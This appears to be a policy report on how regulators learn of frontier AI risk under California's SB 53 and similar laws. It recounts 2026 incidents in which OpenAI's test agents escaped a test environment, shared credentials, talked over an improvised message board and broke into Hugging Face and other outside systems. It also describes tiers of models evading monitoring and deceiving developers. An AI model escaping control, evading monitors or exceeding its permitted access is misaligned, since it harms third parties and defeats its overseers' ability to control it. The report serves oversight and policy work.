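# How regulators learn that an AI developer is creating unreasonable risk

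## What does a regulator need to know, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Governments have begun to regulate them because of the damage a single failure could do. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. California's frontier AI law calls such a danger a "catastrophic risk" if it could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

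Much of the law on dangerous products starts from an injury. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental drug overdose recently sued OpenAI, claiming that its ChatGPT-4o model was defective. In a case like this, the death prompts the inquiry, and the family has strong reason to bring evidence forward.

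In pre-harm enforcement, a public authority penalizes a company, or orders it to change course, for creating a risk before the risk has injured anyone. Food inspectors do this when they fine a restaurant for a warm refrigerator even though no customer has fallen ill. The case for acting early is strong for catastrophic risks, because a fine after a catastrophe would repair very little. But without a victim or damage, nothing prompts an investigation, so the authority has to learn of the dangerous conduct in some other way while there is still time to stop it. If it seldom does, the penalty gives a developer little reason to take care.

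### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 is the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

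SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks. It must also report certain serious incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about its risks. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable whether or not anyone gets hurt, so SB 53 is in this respect a pre-harm law.

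SB 53 is based on the idea of "trust but verify". A working group that Newsom had convened set out the idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener then rebuilt his bill around it, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. They say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

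*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would rest on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports this criticism. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess its risks, but the law doesn't require it to hire any or provide for routine inspections. Even Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the law and include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-leader of the California working group, want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

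### Four degrees of visibility

What a regulator needs to know depends on what the law forbids. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that has failed the developer's own tests. To prove most violations, the Attorney General therefore has to establish what the developer promised and what it then did. If a statement was false, the developer's state of mind matters too, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator enforcing a rule against unreasonable risk would need to know more, because it would have to estimate how dangerous the model is and what further precautions would have cost. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained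 such a rule.

Some of these facts are easy to see from outside, while others are almost invisible. The easiest violation to spot is a missing document. If a developer releases a new model without publishing a safety report on its website, any journalist or competitor can notice. But they also have to know that the law covers the developer, which depends on computing power, and nobody can determine that from a finished model. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Some required documents are also confidential. If a developer fails to send the state its periodic summary of the risks from internal use, only the developer and the office expecting it will know.

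A false statement is harder to detect because it can read just like a true one. For example, a report might say that outside biologists tested whether the released model would help with weapons, when they had seen only an earlier version. The biologists and the employees who arranged the work would know the claim was false, but an ordinary reader could not tell unless the developer had published something else that contradicted it.

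A regulator also needs to know when a developer has skipped tests it promised to run, and when staff are using risky models only inside the company. A developer's framework might require a check for sabotage before a new model may write code for the company's own systems, and a manager might waive the check to meet a deadline. Perhaps a few dozen people could know about the waiver. No customer would have used the model, and outsiders would have no public evidence to compare with the promise.

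Outsiders do sometimes suspect from a developer's own publications that it skipped a precaution. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework tied that rating to safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that, without a definitive test of such independence, it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its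 own experts.

The watchdog could get this far because OpenAI had published both the promise and the rating. To go further, someone would need the test results and the internal discussion of them. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with legal powers had asked for the results or the discussion.

Finally, the developer itself may not have noticed the danger. A model might have found a way around the company's monitoring software, leaving evidence only in logs that nobody has read. Neither the company nor its employees can report a danger they don't know about. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a company that does not look for incidents will have none to report. The company may not even have broken the law, if it ran every test it promised in its framework.

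A legal duty to look for serious incidents would narrow this gap. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models for such incidents during training and evaluation. The month before, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The request may have been partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties would fall hardest on smaller competitors, though he said they might still be necessary.

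### Why so little shows from outside

Developers use their models before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot see them. Testing a model just before its release does not address the risks of this earlier use. The evaluation group METR observed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that release testing suits products like cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer. But an AI model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. SB 53 partly reflects this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but it requires public reports only when a developer makes a model available to others.

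Trade secrecy hides much more. When a developer publishes a document under SB 53, it may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. Much of this secrecy is legitimate. For example, a detailed account of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them.

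Confidentiality agreements bind many of the people who know about a developer's risks. SB 53 forbids contracts that would stop certain safety staff from going to the authorities, but outside testing firms have no such protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that these firms usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it can be published.

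Only the developer can run some tests, such as those that require a version of the model without its safeguards or records of how the company trained it. Most outside assessments rely on public information and the product that anyone can buy, according to Brundage and colleagues. Published results seldom give the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot see whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A regulator also needs to know things that even a good test of the model will not reveal, such as whether managers ignored the result or the company guards the model's files badly. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have some interest in demand for audits, but their account of how little is public closely fits the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

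### Five routes to a regulator

Knowledge of a violation can reach a regulator by five routes:

- The developer reports on itself, because the law requires it or because the story would come out anyway.
- An employee tells the authorities.
- An independent auditor checks the developer's conduct against its promises and passes on the findings.
- An official inspector demands records, questions staff or tests a model without waiting for a report.
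- An outsider, such as a victim, a journalist or a watchdog group, notices something and complains.

An outsider can notice that a document is missing or that two published documents contradict each other. Usually only employees, and auditors or inspectors with access to the records, know that a developer skipped a test. A danger the developer has overlooked will surface only when someone runs a new test or reads the neglected logs, or when the model does damage.

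Which authority receives the information depends on the place and the kind of violation.

- California's Attorney General takes reports from employees and is the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53. The office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).
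- California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries on internal use. It must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public, but it has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, in the view of the Institute for Law & AI.
- New York's authorities will receive incident reports within 72 hours, a deadline that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
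- Illinois's authorities will oversee a law that adds independent audits to the transparency rules which, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows, all three states share.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which may include false claims about safety.
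- The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology.

At the federal level, developers mostly choose what to share. A June 2026 executive order invites them to give the government early access to certain models but does not require it, according to Faegre Drinker. The safety standards that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September are also voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

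The Commerce Department has shown how abruptly a regulator can issue an order before any harm occurs. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as ClearanceJobs (2026) reported. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that were already known. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders had to guess what officials had learned and from whom.

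## What must developers report about themselves, and what may they keep quiet?

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, so the easiest way for a state to learn of a danger is to make the developer disclose it. SB 53 requires release reports and incident reports from every frontier developer and bans them all from making false statements. Only large developers must also provide a safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use. Some of this information reaches the public and some reaches only a few officials. At several points, the developer itself decides whether it has anything to disclose.

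### What the public sees

The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics that a safety framework must address. They include the thresholds at which a developer would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Another topic is the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the people and software monitoring it. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum threshold or safeguard. The developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

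Frontier developers must report on a new model by the time they release it. Smaller ones have to provide little more than product information, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did to follow their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a model to describe how they tested it.

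The developer has some control over when it owes a report. Giving a model to another company mainly for testing or development does not count as a release. An update requires a new report only if it substantially changes the model, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

### What only the state sees

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would arguably have nothing to send, though it might have broken a promise in its framework to carry out the assessment.

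A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be very short. The state's reporting system has to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

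The California Legislature exempted these documents and employees' reports from public records requests on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The law has no such provision for the internal-use summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and it is unclear whether this includes the Attorney General's lawyers, who would have to bring any case.

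From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Until then, the public has no official count of incidents or employee reports. Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to keep the summaries very general to avoid identifying a company.

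Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the system developers use. This could help if, for example, a company found a developer's model inside its network. But the person reporting has to explain why the event qualifies, and an outsider will seldom know enough about what happened inside the developer to do that.

California might eventually receive fewer reports directly. Its Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of SB 53's if the federal rule is at least about as strict, even if that rule doesn't require developers to report to California.

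### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and each has gaps:

- Stolen or altered weights: someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and stored them for later, the developer would not have to report the theft.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. If the harm itself has to reach the scale in the law's definition, which seems the natural reading, this leaves out near misses and smaller disasters. A poisoner who killed ten people with a model's help would not count. Nor would a criminal who used a model to do $200 million of damage to a hospital chain.
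- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and stole data without hurting anyone, the event would fall outside this category.
- Deception of the developer: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category needs no injury. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, deception aimed only at users or other companies, and escapes that involve no deception at all.

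Deception of the developer is therefore the only incident certain to be reportable before anyone is harmed. The 24-hour deadline has the same weakness, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The legislature described a more ambitious purpose in its findings, which was to let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. In the law's employee protections, it used a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

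One argument for a short list of reportable incidents is that developers run huge numbers of tests and models misbehave in many of them, so a broad duty could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California still has to make. But a state could limit the number of reports without waiting for injuries, for instance by requiring one whenever a model gets into an outside system or someone steals the weights.

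The developer first decides which incidents the law requires it to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, describes an internal plan covering a wide range of safety incidents. Staff may hear of an incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They investigate it, judge its severity and then assess whether the law requires a report. If they conclude that it doesn't, OpenAI may hold a detailed record of an incident that no official knows about. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but less reason to report when in doubt, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

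### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in even though it fell outside these rules. On August 21 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The proposed duty to monitor models during training and evaluation would cover only a narrow class of serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined them as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI's own tighter security had taken "substantial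 engineering work" and delayed its research.

The definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but fits other serious events less well. A model that took over its developer's own servers would not have compromised a third party. A model that wiped another company's files, or ran copies of itself on that company's computers, might never touch confidential information. The proposed stronger cybersecurity might prevent some of these events, but the duty to monitor would not clearly cover them.

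Monitoring would make a developer more likely to discover an incident, but under the present definitions the developer could keep most of what it found to itself. To give regulators earlier warning, California would also have to widen the list of reportable incidents.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law is similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to publish an annual framework that also covers risks from internal use, and all frontier developers will have to publish a report before releasing a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The most visible difference is New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

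Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three state laws as apparently coordinated, with Illinois adding independent audits. John Bailey, who compared the three laws for AEI, thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply and sets deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the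 environment.

| Law | In force | What developers disclose | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public framework, updated yearly, and release reports | 72 hours |
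| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Public framework, with independent audits | Reports required |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Full framework and model reports to the AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

For enforcement before harm occurs, what a developer must report matters more than how quickly it must report it. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured, and so is a model copying its own weights out of the company. A developer that signed the code could therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office within five days without having to report it to California at all. New York's regulators will learn of events sooner because the state's deadline is shorter, but only of events that its law covers.

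The EU also receives more detail in private. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its complete framework for California and the public summary of a separate framework for the EU. OpenAI promises to update risk reports after release only for models covered by the AI Act. This includes checking every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need revising. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

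### Checking a release against a promise

Outsiders can catch a breach from public documents only when the developer has made a specific promise and publishes enough to show whether it kept it. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to apply a certain safeguard to any model above a certain level of risk. If the system card for a new model puts it above that level but doesn't mention the safeguard, anyone can see the mismatch.

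The Midas Project did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI had already defended itself in the safety report it released with the model, arguing that the extra safeguards were only for models able to work independently for long periods.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's defense. He thought the framework's wording was unambiguous and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even on OpenAI's reading, the company couldn't prove that the model lacked the relevant independence. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI based its answer on its proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

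Outsiders can judge Calvin's objection more easily because it depends on a published text. It also shows how little SB 53 demanded, since OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and published the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. The Midas Project's second argument raises a harder problem, which is how to handle doubt when a safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure reliably. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer. OpenAI wrote in its later framework that it had sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, but it gave this as an example of caution and did not promise to do it every time.

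The second complaint, in September, concerned information that OpenAI had not published. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of at least three violations, involving a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had set out risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of these risks.

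The gap matters most for loss of control. At tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. At tier 2, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring while doing work at the level of a human expert. At tier 3, its developer can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading control. If OpenAI had published Astra's tier, the public would have learned roughly how much the company trusted its monitoring of the model, less than two months after other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment.

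OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra against that framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no category for loss of control, so those results could not fill the most important gap.

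The strength of the complaint depends on what OpenAI promised. The Midas Project took the framework as a commitment to rate every new model, but OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promises to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but doesn't specifically mention tiers. However, it says without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk. It also says that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms would be.

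A second argument under SB 53 doesn't depend on the tiers. A large developer must summarize in its release report the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk, it had to publish a summary of the results; otherwise, it seems to have departed from its own description of what it does. OpenAI could answer that other tests in the system card assessed this risk under different names. The Attorney General would need the internal record of the release decision to settle the matter.

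Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the complaint opens with the break-in, not the missing risk tiers.

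### Can a developer avoid a breach by promising little?

The main objection to SB 53's approach is that it punishes developers for breaking promises they write themselves. A company takes much less legal risk by promising "appropriate" measures than by committing to a precise test and a precise safeguard that critics can check. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

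OpenAI's documents give the objection some support. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and that document tied particular safeguards to a particular risk rating. Three months later OpenAI published a separate, much more cautiously worded framework for legal purposes. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework would continue to guide its own practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires. The split has an ordinary explanation, since the new document also had to satisfy European rules. But OpenAI may now be able to depart from some of its more specific commitments without violating the framework that SB 53 enforces.

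Defenders of the law can reply that a vague framework does not excuse a false statement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by a developer about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, wherever they appear. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have run a test under the Preparedness Framework, it could be liable even though that document is no longer its framework for SB 53. However loosely a developer words its framework, it must also summarize its assessments in the release report and disclose how far outsiders took part. Leaving this out is itself a violation.

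This reply works well for facts. A regulator can check records to see whether a test took place, who ran it and what it found, and vague promises don't help a developer who lies about these things. California's suit against OpenAI relies on a similar idea under older law. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

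The reply is much weaker when a developer is honest but promises little. A company that promises only to take appropriate measures, takes weak ones and describes them accurately has not lied or left anything out. Vague promises also make false claims of compliance harder to prove, because almost any conduct can fit them. SB 53 protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer might use that protection by arguing that its own ambiguous sentence allowed what it did.

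Requiring a minimum level of detail in frameworks would help. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail frameworks should contain as one of the choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so the Attorney General could argue that a framework too vague to describe the developer's approach does not comply. But the law doesn't expressly give any agency the power to write standards for frameworks. Unless a court accepts that argument or the legislature amends the law, developers will keep deciding how much they can be held to.

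## How did regulators learn of the 2026 hacks by AI developers' own agents?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organizations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. Neither company had meant its agents to access these systems, so these were loss-of-control incidents. They are the best evidence so far of how regulators learn of dangerous conduct, because many of the dates are public.

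### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11, 2026. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agents shared login credentials for the site on July 10 and had spread across several of its computing clusters by July 12. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

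Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company's monitoring had detected it earlier that week. The company used a language model to sort its security alerts, then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack, but didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but could not have told them that a frontier developer was responsible.

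OpenAI found out three days after this announcement. On July 19 a security alert flagged odd use of login credentials inside its network, where the agents were still active. Staff began stopping the tests, and on July 20 they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly admitted its role on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

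The California Attorney General's Office gives a different account in its later lawsuit, saying that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first and it then contacted Hugging Face. The two versions may be partly compatible, since Hugging Face's announcement had been public for three days and could have helped OpenAI make the connection. If OpenAI's version is right, a developer can discover such an attack without the victim's help, though in this case it took eight days. Under California's version, OpenAI might have remained unaware for much longer if its agents had attacked a less watchful company.

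In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered that the agents were communicating. They fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Both accounts accept that there were warning signs, but they differ over how much OpenAI is to blame for not acting on them.

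OpenAI released the details in stages. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and promised a technical report. A week later it added seven bullet points, disclosing in one that the models had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. Forlini (2026) pointed out on July 29, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that Hugging Face had already published far more. OpenAI gave a presentation at a security conference on August 5 and published its 37-page technical report on August 26, five weeks after admitting its role.

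The August 26 account contained some embarrassing facts, including the sightings in May. It also showed that the agents had reached another outsider before Hugging Face. On July 9, an agent had taken control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warning signs in May and most of the following week, when the agents broke deeper into OpenAI's own network before anyone noticed.

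### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Pho reported on September 9 that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, probably because the agents took data and credentials but did not physically hurt anyone. The law also covers deception of the developer, which needs no injury, but the state would have had to conclude that the agents got around OpenAI's controls by deceiving the company. Scott Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed his original bill instead of SB 53.

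A duty to report the attack would not have informed California any sooner. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen after that announcement, and the short report that SB 53 requires might have added little to OpenAI's first statement.

A duty to report the earlier warning signs might have made more difference. If California had required developers to report any unauthorized internet access by a model under test, with a 15-day deadline starting in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. This assumes that a company "discovers" an incident when one of its teams sees it, even if senior staff don't hear about it. For the report to help the state, an official would also have had to understand a short report better than OpenAI's leaders understood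 the evidence in their own systems. Still, a duty to report might have forced someone at OpenAI to tell senior staff what the team had seen.

### The wiki, the health site and the government websites

More cases came to light in September. On September 4, Reuters reported the earliest, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, says, citing the Reuters report, that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three writers have worked inside a frontier developer or help AI whistleblowers, and they were arguing against self-regulation. But if they are right about the sequence, OpenAI knew of the hijacking well before the public did, and the delay came from its decision not to publish.

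On September 23 the press reported that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health site, which Koch identifies as a site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A report that day also described an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. Reports about US government websites followed on September 25. Koch does not say who discovered the Australian and US incidents, or when the agents were active. If OpenAI found them during the review it began in July, it may have known about them for up to two months before the press did. The agencies running the sites might also have noticed the activity themselves. California's complaint says only that "OpenAI and third parties" identified further attacks after the one on Hugging Face.

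OpenAI had said on July 28 that it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly. There is a reasonable case for doing this before going public, because owners need time to change passwords and repair the weakness, and publicity could attract other attackers. But this doesn't explain why a company would keep the information from officials who could receive it in confidence. Koch reports that OpenAI also refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

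### The letter, the investigations and the lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Pennsylvania, Texas, Florida and Alabama, responded publicly in August, after OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they wrote to the company demanding that it preserve every document that might be relevant, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Most of the evidence was inside the company, so they needed OpenAI to preserve it.

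The Pennsylvania announcement also says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was for internal use only and was being tested when the attack happened. This matters because SB 53 does not require a release report for a model used only internally.

California was not among the 15 states. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from a year earlier, when he approved its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. But in that statement he did not claim to have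 known about the warning signs in May.

The California Department of Justice served its subpoena at the end of September. At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been under way for months.

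According to CBS and ABC reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), the FTC opened the inquiry in the summer to look for unfair or deceptive practices and planned to request information from the companies and from METR. Neither broadcaster described the specific conduct under investigation, so the inquiry could have begun before the attack on Hugging Face, but that would not mean the FTC knew the attack was coming.

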